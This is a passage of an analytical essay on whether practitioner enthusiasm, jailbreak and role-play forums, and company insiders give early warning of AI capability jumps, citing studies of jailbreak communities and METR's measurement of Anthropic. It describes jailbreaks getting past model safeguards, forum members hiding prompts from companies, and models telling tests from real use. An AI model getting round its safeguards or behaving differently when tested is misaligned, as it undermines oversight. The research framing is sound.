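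The burst in late January came roughly five to nine weeks before the Chinese restrictions. That would have been useful warning for a security team or a regulator, because growth in stars and installations showed that many inexperienced people were giving an agent access to their accounts. The main security flaw became public in the same month, so the burst gave no comparable warning of it.

### New models and new packaging

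An observer can compare the release dates of the model and the software on the day a burst begins:

| | AutoGPT | Coding agents | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | About two weeks old | New | Already public |
| Software | New | Nine months old, in Claude Code's case | Two months old, newly popular |
| What users found | Loops and unfinished work | Code that usually worked | Useful help with serious security risks |
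| What the enthusiasm showed | Demand for agents | A reliability threshold | Rapid deployment |

AutoGPT is the hardest case to classify from dates alone, because the framework and the model it ran on, GPT-4, were both new. The GAIA results mostly settle how to classify it, since adding AutoGPT barely improved GPT-4's total score.

A new agent framework can make a much larger difference than AutoGPT did. On Princeton HAL's leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at its high reasoning setting scored 64% with one framework and 36% with another. The system that passed the human average on GAIA in June 2026 combined four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both ten months old.

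Enthusiasm for a new framework can be a sign of better elicitation. A tester could check this by giving the same model the same tasks in the new framework and in the best older one. In OpenClaw's case, the evidence was mostly anecdotal. UN University repeats a story about an agent that negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car by email while its user slept. Opus 4.5 might have been able to write the same emails in Claude Code. OpenClaw's clearer contribution was to put such a model in the messaging apps that people already used and leave it running.

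The two winter bursts were probably connected. AutoGPT had earlier offered ordinary users an agent that could act on its own, but GPT-4, the model it ran on, kept losing track of the task. OpenClaw offered a similar agent after models had become much better at long tasks, so that improvement may have made its popularity possible. An observer who treated the January burst as evidence of another improvement would have counted the same gain twice.

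### An open case: 3D models and games

Willison claims in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that the leading models became very good at 3D modelling over about four months in 2026, and then passed a threshold in game development. Nobody has yet tested this newer claim properly. Willison first noticed the modelling ability with Claude Fable 5, and thinks it improved greatly with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 models, among others.

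His early experiments with games went badly. On 5 August, he had Fable 5 make a raccoon heist game that looked convincing but played poorly. Two days later, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced a better version that became dull after about 90 seconds. In a talk that September, he used these failures to reassure his audience that people still had a role in designing games.

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. In October, Willison asked the model to make a strategy game he was developing a lot more fun. It spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing the game, which he says went from boring to deeply entertaining. He has since made several other games that kept him interested, and people at two conferences have shown him projects that felt to him like worthwhile games.

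Willison's account is useful because he recorded his failures and changed his mind within weeks. But the two games he compared differed in too many ways. The August one was a raccoon game made from a single prompt, while the October one was a strategy game he had already been working on. The October game also received 12 hours of extra work and a direct instruction to make it fun. He judged the results himself, and people often enjoy a game more when they helped to make it.

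His sense of an inflection point is also not a substitute for the benchmarks. In the same article, he hadn't decided whether Fable 5.2 was another inflection point or an incremental improvement, although its ECI score was far enough above the previous record to count as a jump. He was more confident about games, which had no established measurement.

In a fair test, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 would each build games from the same 20 descriptions, with the same tools, instructions and 12-hour limit. Strangers would play the games without knowing which model had made them, and researchers would record how many chose to continue after 30 minutes. A game would count as a success if half its players continued. If Opus 5.5 had crossed a reliability threshold, it would succeed on most of the descriptions and Fable 5 on only a few. If Fable 5 did just as well, the extra time and better instructions would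 be a more likely explanation than the new model.

The claim about 3D modelling is easier to check. Testers could have a series of AI models reproduce the same objects and use software to measure how closely the shapes match. The result would count as a capability jump only if the autumn models beat the trend from earlier ones by a margin fixed in advance, such as six months of progress. Good results would confirm a gain in 3D modelling even if the games were still dull.

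Game sales could later provide evidence of how good models are at making games, but they would be hard to interpret. Willison describes a "full-blown culture war" among independent game developers over AI-assisted programming, which gives some of them a reason to hide their use of AI. The number of games whose makers disclose using AI could therefore stay low even if models had become good at making games.

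## Jailbreak and role-play communities

Jailbreak users try to get past a model's refusals. Role-players write stories with a model that plays one or more of the characters. Both groups try prompts that few benchmark designers would think of, so they may come across abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show.

Jailbreak and role-play communities also try many prompts. Suppose one prompt in a thousand brings out a hidden ability. A test team that tries 20 prompts has about a 2% chance of finding it, while a forum whose members try 5,000 has about a 99% chance. Gwern, an independent writer who experimented heavily with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, argued that "sampling" (having the model generate text) "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". If one prompt fails, a better one might still succeed.

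A busy forum also produces more lucky answers. If a model guesses the solution to a hard problem 1% of the time, 5,000 attempts will give about 50 correct solutions, and people will post those.

### Three different findings

A surprising post from one of these communities could show that a safeguard failed, that a model had a hidden ability, or that a new ability exists. A different check is needed for each:

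| Finding | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard failed | A model that normally refuses writes a gory scene for a novel | Ask for an equally difficult scene that it doesn't refuse |
| A hidden ability | A model solves sums that it usually gets wrong | Give the same model new sums, with the old prompt and the new one |
| A new ability | A new model solves sums that the old one can't | Give both models the same sums, with the best known prompt for each |

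Most jailbreaks show only that a safeguard failed. For example, a model that can write a tense scene without blood could probably have written a gory one before the jailbreak. Safeguards can hide an ability from the public, but developers can test the model without them, so they may learn nothing new from a jailbreak.

### What GPT-3 users found in 2020

Step-by-step reasoning is the best example of users finding a hidden ability. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and gave a limited number of people direct access. Others used it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose paid "Dragon" mode ran on a version of GPT-3.

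GPT-3 failed at most multiplication when it had to give the answer immediately. In July 2020, according to Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, users found that they could coax it into solving such problems by having a fictional character work through them in steps. To multiply 23 by 17, for example, the character might write:

23 × 10 = 230
23 × 7 = 161
230 + 161 = 391

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. Writing down 230 and 161 lets it use those results for later tokens instead of doing the whole calculation at once.

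Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists several of the original posts. Players on 4chan's video game board got the method to work by talking to Holo, a wolf character from an anime series. On 17 July, a Twitter user called kleptid reported that GPT-3 could also check possible answers one after another. In Robertson's *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* (2020), an AI Dungeon user had GPT-3 add up a list of numbers by repeatedly removing the first one and adding it to a running total. GPT-3 managed small sums but struggled with large ones.

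Academic groups described versions of the technique in 2021. *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities*, published that year by Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, described bots that wrote out an intermediate step before scoring a piece of text. The paper that named the technique chain-of-thought prompting appeared in January 2022, about 18 months after kleptid's posts. *The Atlantic* covered the players' discovery in April 2026, nearly six years after they made it.

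The technique can greatly improve results. In 2022, Google's PaLM model scored 18% on a set of school maths word problems when its prompt contained ordinary examples, and 57% when the examples wrote out their reasoning. The model was the same both times, so the better prompt brought out an ability it already had. But OpenAI had reached 55% the year before with a system trained specially for such problems. The new score was therefore a jump compared with PaLM's score on the ordinary prompt, but only two points above the previous record.

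Developers later trained models to reason this way by default. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes particularly large recent gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to models using more computing power to generate intermediate steps. The players had found an ingredient of a real capability jump, but the AI Dungeon posts appeared just over four years before OpenAI's first reasoning model, much too early to warn of the jump.

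Their discovery also shows a weakness of testing before release. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, points out that a public model proved, a year and a half after its developers described it, to be much more capable than people had thought. He suggests that reliable evaluation before release may not be possible. Bengio and colleagues add the newer difficulty that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until after release.

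### Could anyone have recognised the signal?

A few people saw that AI Dungeon players had found something important. In July 2020, the economics blog Marginal Revolution published an email from a reader impressed by players' conversations with GPT-3 (*GPT-3, etc*, 2020). The reader had expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 20 to 50 years, but now thought that future textbooks might date "preliminary AGI" to 2020 or 2021. The email praised GPT-3's code, poetry, translation and pharmacology lessons but didn't mention step-by-step arithmetic, the most important discovery. Even an attentive enthusiast could miss it, and a count of excited posts would not have revealed it.

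AI Dungeon was also a poor place to test GPT-3. On 2 August, its creator, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), revealed that the first response to any custom prompt came from the older GPT-2. The company had also trained its version of GPT-3 on text adventures and gave it only about the last 1,000 tokens of the story. Failures were therefore probably less informative than successes, because if a model adapted for adventure games could multiply, the original probably could too.

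But the successes were hard to repeat. One person who tried to reproduce Robertson's result got a muddled answer and had no better luck with other players' examples. Robertson replied that users had to keep correcting the model rather than give up after one response. Another commenter worried that the most popular examples would be the ones where it was hardest to see how much the human had contributed.

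Prominent critics reached the opposite conclusion. In *MIT Technology Review* that August, Marcus and Davis (2020) reported major problems in every area of reasoning and comprehension they tested. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed responses in 157 tests. According to Gwern, they first used AI Dungeon to look for questions that GPT-3 would fail, and the original GPT-3 then solved half of those the game got wrong. Their results showed that GPT-3 was unreliable, but not how well it would do with better prompts.

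The Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, offered clearer evidence. GPT-3 scored below chance on it in OpenAI's own paper. Gwern's directory lists a 2020 write-up by a user named Brockman, who reached 69% with better prompting, a score that anyone with access to the model could have checked.

Testers could also have checked the arithmetic by giving GPT-3 one attempt at each of 200 new multiplication problems, half with a request for the answer and half with a fixed prompt asking a character to work it out. A large difference in accuracy would have confirmed the hidden ability within days, so the posts were a usable lead. They were much weaker as a warning on their own, because they looked like the many other astonishing GPT-3 stories that summer.

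### Who takes part

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023 about their attempts to make language models misbehave. They started with the most active people in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The participants included Google and Microsoft employees, students, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Twenty-four were men, partly because most of the women and non-binary people the researchers approached declined.

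Curiosity and fun were the main motives, although some participants also wanted to reduce harm. Participants shared their methods openly and were careful to credit other people's ideas. Some used the language of magic, calling prompts spells and models demons. Inie and colleagues chose to study open, non-malicious sharing, so their findings don't describe people who keep their methods secret or want to cause harm.

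Ordinary users also try to jailbreak chatbots, though few are looking for new abilities. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 UK adults in June and July 2024, all of whom used a chatbot at least weekly. Over a quarter had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give. They were about equally likely to cite entertainment, exploring the chatbot's limits and wanting specific information. One respondent was writing a book that contained a gory scene, and another thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

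Role-players often post about things other than model capability. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examines Reddit discussions about Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with fictional characters. Users ask each other for advice on building characters and dealing with addiction, and share tools for moving to rival services. *Me and My Bot* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of more than 3,300 posts about romantic AI companions, which found that users talked less about romance than about the technical and company decisions that affected it. When one company removed part of its service, many users posted on Reddit about grief and betrayal. Someone who only counted posts could mistake such a burst for excitement about a better model.

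### How findings spread

Jailbreak prompts usually start in chat groups and forums. Of the jailbreaks tracked in *PrompTrend* (2025), 42.9% first appeared on Discord, a chat service. According to *Do Anything Now* (2023), prompts reached ordinary websites on average 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. An analyst who followed only the websites would therefore get any warning about three weeks later.

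One of those sites, JailbreakChat, ran from early 2023 to 2024. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that users voted for prompts that worked and against those that didn't, and could change their votes at any time. The votes were therefore a better record of what worked than GitHub stars are. But they showed whether safeguards had failed, not whether models had become more capable.

Professional researchers also learn from these communities. One researcher interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) became interested in attacking models to find their weaknesses after seeing anonymous users discuss how to "tame" a social chatbot. Inie and colleagues report that a few highly active users built collections of jailbreaks that AI developers consulted.

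### After ChatGPT

Jailbreak sharing grew rapidly after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone who could read and write could now try to get round a model's rules and judge the result. Inie and colleagues found that people published failures within hours of each major company's next release.

The press soon noticed. CNBC reported on ChatGPT jailbreaks on 6 February 2023. Ten days later, the *New York Times* published columnist Kevin Roose's long conversation with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, in which the chatbot wrote that it loved him.

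A much more capable model, GPT-4, followed on 14 March, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. OpenAI had finished training it the previous August, before ChatGPT was public, and jailbreaks of ChatGPT revealed nothing about it. A loose scoring rule would still count the burst of jailbreaks as a successful warning. Microsoft later confirmed that the Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4, so Bing's early users had tried the new model about five weeks before OpenAI announced it. But much of the public discussion was about Bing's disturbing behaviour, which was a poor guide to how well it could reason or write code.

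People kept sharing jailbreaks throughout 2023. The next clear step on the ECI came with OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024, and there is no good evidence that jailbreak activity predicted it.

### Why the activity is hard to interpret

Stronger safeguards can increase jailbreak activity without any change in ability. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 351 people said that a chatbot had refused a task at least once, and 231 (about two-thirds) said they had tried to get round a refusal. If twice as many people met refusals and reacted in the same way, the number trying would double. Activity could also fall just as ability jumped, if a company relaxed its rules when it released a much better model.

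Claims about dangerous abilities are especially hard to check. A jailbreak user who gets a detailed answer about chemistry may not know whether it is correct. The answer could contain nothing useful even though the safeguard failed. Checking the answer would take an expert, and publishing enough detail for others to repeat the test could itself be harmful.

Some of the most skilled users also avoid attention. *Do Anything Now* describes a group of related prompts that took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Discord members had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, so that companies wouldn't detect them. If a community like this found a hidden ability, public counts might not reflect it for months.

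## Jumps that begin inside AI companies

The premise that practitioners meet new abilities before institutions do is weakest when a company keeps its best model to itself, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026. Members of jailbreak forums can't test a model they can't reach, and outside programmers can't star it, download it or refuse to work without it.

### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

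Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before similar models became common. Many of the partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks.

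On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell held an urgent meeting with bank chief executives about Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). Many of the executives were already in Washington for another event, as Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) notes, which made the meeting easier to arrange. Even so, the officials probably knew about Mythos before the announcement, since Anthropic had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with the US government.

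Most programmers could only read about the model. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the restriction the same day. Public access came two months later and was soon interrupted:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview; officials meet bank chiefs | 0 |
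| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public | 63 |
| 12 June | US export controls take Fable 5 offline | 66 |
| 30 June | The US government lifts the controls | 84 |
| 1 July | Public access starts to return | 85 |

Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that blocked security work. Anthropic launched it alongside the more restricted Mythos 5, and US export controls covered both models, according to Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) links the controls to a jailbreak. The export-control order barred access for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s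 return* reports that the government lifted the controls after the company agreed to security commitments.

The reverse gap lasted 63 days, from the announcement to the first public access, or 85 days if the three days in June don't count. A few practitioners, security staff at the partner organisations, were using the model before the announcement, but an observer who counted stars or forum posts would have missed them.

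Other practitioners responded quickly once they had access. Two days after the release, Willison described Fable 5 as "relentlessly proactive". When he asked it to help fix a display fault in a web browser, it built its own screenshot tool and set up a small server to log what was happening. Willison later called the model an inflection point because it could solve problems by brute force if he gave it a clear goal and the tools it needed.

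An alarm based on the gap between enthusiasm and attention would probably not have gone off. Posts must have surged in June, but so must press coverage, because the government banned the model within three days. Complaints about the ban would also have inflated the post count.

It is less clear that Mythos was a capability jump. Anthropic's version of the ECI shows a step of about eight points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, roughly six months of progress at the company's earlier rate. But on the public ECI, a line through earlier record scores predicted Fable 5's score almost exactly. If Mythos Preview had already reached that score on 7 April, it would have been only about 2.4 points above the line, or two months ahead of the trend.

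Cybersecurity is a better candidate for a jump. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The maintainers could check and fix these flaws without using the model. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints for many unfixed flaws so that it could later prove what it had found. Outsiders therefore had some evidence of the ability two months before they could try it, but it came from the company's announcement rather than a burst of enthusiasm.

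### The unit distance result

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Four points form four such pairs when arranged as a unit square, and five when arranged as two unit equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

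Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). They could do this without using the model, so even they may not have learned what else it could do. Hobbyists could not test the model, so their posts could not have reflected the new ability before OpenAI revealed the result. They might have guessed from public models' progress in mathematics that such a result was coming, but so could anyone who followed benchmark scores.

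The proof shows that the model had the ability by May 2026, and it may have had it earlier. One success can't show how often the model would solve problems of similar difficulty.

### Could the private frontier move far ahead?

Cotra and the writers of Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, have considered a much longer reverse gap, in which a company's internal models pull far ahead of anything the public can use. The argument goes roughly like this:

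1. A company trains a model that speeds up AI research.
2. Its staff use that model to build a better one before outsiders have access to the first.
3. Each new model speeds up the next, so the company's lead over its rivals grows.
4. The company can now win customers with a product only slightly better than its rivals', and has little reason to release its best model.

Cotra worries, according to Mogensen and Stockton, that a dangerous acceleration could be under way long before the public sees any evidence of it. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, a reading that is much harder to defend when the company's internal models are included. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary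 users do. Even an outsider with the same model might therefore underestimate what the company could do with it.

Comparisons between public and internal models need consistent dates. If an analyst plots public models by release date but internal models by the date they were finished, two months before they would have been released, a year of steady progress would appear to take ten months and look 1.2 times as fast. This error is too small to explain a doubling in the pace of progress, but it could account for part of one.

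The usual reply is that companies need revenue too much to hold back their best products. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, written partly in response to *AI 2027*, argues that steep industrial competition was probably the biggest force behind AI progress in 2025. A lot of money is at stake. In October 2026, Stewart put annual revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI.

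The known intervals give this reply some support:

| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | Public release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when training finished | 14 March 2023 | About seven months |
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | 7 April 2026 at the latest | 9 June 2026 | At least 63 days |
| Mythos 5.2 | 23 September 2026 at the latest | 9 November 2026 | At least 47 days |

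The two recent delays appear much shorter than GPT-4's, but both are minimums. Anthropic's partners had used Mythos for weeks before April, and METR had to receive Mythos 5.2 before reaching a judgement in September. dprkay found a smaller difference by another method. Two unreleased models on METR's graph of Anthropic's progress share dates with public ones, and their scores differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. At the recent rate, that is about three weeks of progress.

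These intervals come only from models that companies chose to release or let outsiders examine. They exclude models that never leave the company, the kind that Cotra worries about. A constant delay also hides more progress as progress speeds up. A two-month delay hides about 2.3 ECI points when progress is 14 points a year, and about 4.7 when it is 28.

Mythos also weakens the argument from revenue. Anthropic planned to charge the partner organisations $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out, so it could sell the model without releasing it to the public. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the company's revenue roughly tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised rate of 81 times. Todd doubted that this growth could last, because there wasn't enough computing power. A company that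 already struggles to serve its customers has less to gain by releasing another expensive model.

### Employees as the early practitioners

Employees can use a model before its release, so their enthusiasm might be an early sign of a jump that outsiders can't yet see. Their spending on coding agents is one possible measure of that enthusiasm. Stewart describes OpenAI's internal spending as "soaring". Using a graph that OpenAI published, dprkay estimates that spending by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500 a day.

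That would be a large expense for an ordinary customer, but OpenAI supplies its own tokens. dprkay suggests that if the figure uses public prices, the real cost might be a tenth as much. The tokens still use computing power that the company could sell or use for training, so heavy use probably means that managers find the agents valuable. It could also mean that new agents use more tokens per task. Outsiders can follow the trend only when OpenAI publishes it.

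Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, calculated that coding agents alone were making Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

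Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In one that Todd describes, one of 18 researchers thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown how badly people judge the effect of AI on their work. Insiders may misjudge how much time the models save them, even if they know the models better than anyone else.

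### METR's measurement of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, offers a check on insiders' enthusiasm. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

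Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration's start in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

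If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. In Cotra's model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the company's methods. Suppose the two used to contribute equally to progress, one unit each. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must contribute three units to double the total to four, which means improving three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

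Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of new methods ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If compute stays the same, research labour must then rise by the square of the speedup, a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times.

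The two figures agree surprisingly well, but Cotra's depends heavily on the assumption that labour has an exponent of 0.5 (a square root). With an exponent of 0.7, the range would fall from between four and nine times to between 2.7 and 4.8 times. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain.

Employees were enthusiastic long before METR's report. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, heavy users reported a median speedup of two times. The card came out nearly a year before METR published its measurement, but about a month after the acceleration began. If factors other than AI did much to start the acceleration, the early reports may also have been right about it for the wrong reason.

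### The November 2026 forecast change

Five days after METR's report appeared, the AI Futures Project, which includes several of the *AI 2027* writers, moved its forecasts much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites the report as the biggest single reason. The group's main forecast is for the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, all of the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress.

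Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Attributing 80% of METR's measured acceleration to AI gives nearly the same number:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of reaching 1.7 by November below 4%. If the true acceleration were 1.4, as METR found when it included all developers, the same calculation would give only 1.32. A large part of the surprise therefore depends on how METR measured one company.

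Most of the group's other methods also gave 2027. They were not fully independent, since one extrapolated Anthropic's figures for how much AI had automated its research and another used self-reported productivity. The method based on self-reports gave mid-2028, and Lifland and colleagues warn that self-reports may be too optimistic.

The group had already been looking for this kind of evidence. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that their favourite basis for forecasting automated coding was how much AI speeds up engineers inside leading companies. Yet their forecasts had shortened only slightly that August. They changed their minds substantially only after an outside assessment, which suggests that they gave insiders' own reports much less weight.

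Mowshowitz found the report unsurprising because people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was accelerating. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks earlier, had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. An analyst who trusted that figure would have learned of the acceleration about six weeks before METR's publication, but by then it had been under way for nearly a year.

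### What insiders gain by speaking

Insiders can benefit from exaggerating their progress. A company that seems to be pulling ahead may attract investors, customers and staff more easily, and calling a model too dangerous to release can also be good publicity. Even so, Anthropic gave up some sales by restricting Mythos, and the flaws it reported were real. This makes its claim more believable than one that involves no lost sales and gives outsiders nothing to check.

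Insiders also have reasons to understate progress. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which applies when AI plausibly doubles the speed of overall progress. In the public version of an August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the actual speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

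Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but it made a close judgment sound settled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

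METR had fewer commercial reasons to favour either answer. It took no payment from Anthropic, but the company supplied free tokens for the work. Anthropic also decided what to redact from the report, and METR says the redactions were meant to avoid helping other AI developers.

Some statements by insiders contain no inside information. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that there was at least a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but he said he based this estimate on public evidence. An observer who treated it as inside information would have counted the same public evidence twice.

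Regular disclosure would make insiders' enthusiasm more useful, because companies could no longer choose the most convenient moment to report it. Cotra has discussed letting a third party combine the companies' figures into an anonymous industry total, but thinks there are so few companies that people could guess each one's figures. Confidential reports to a government agency would protect trade secrets better. But she doubts that a small agency without enough technical staff could interpret the evidence quickly, or convince the public in time if it found something alarming.
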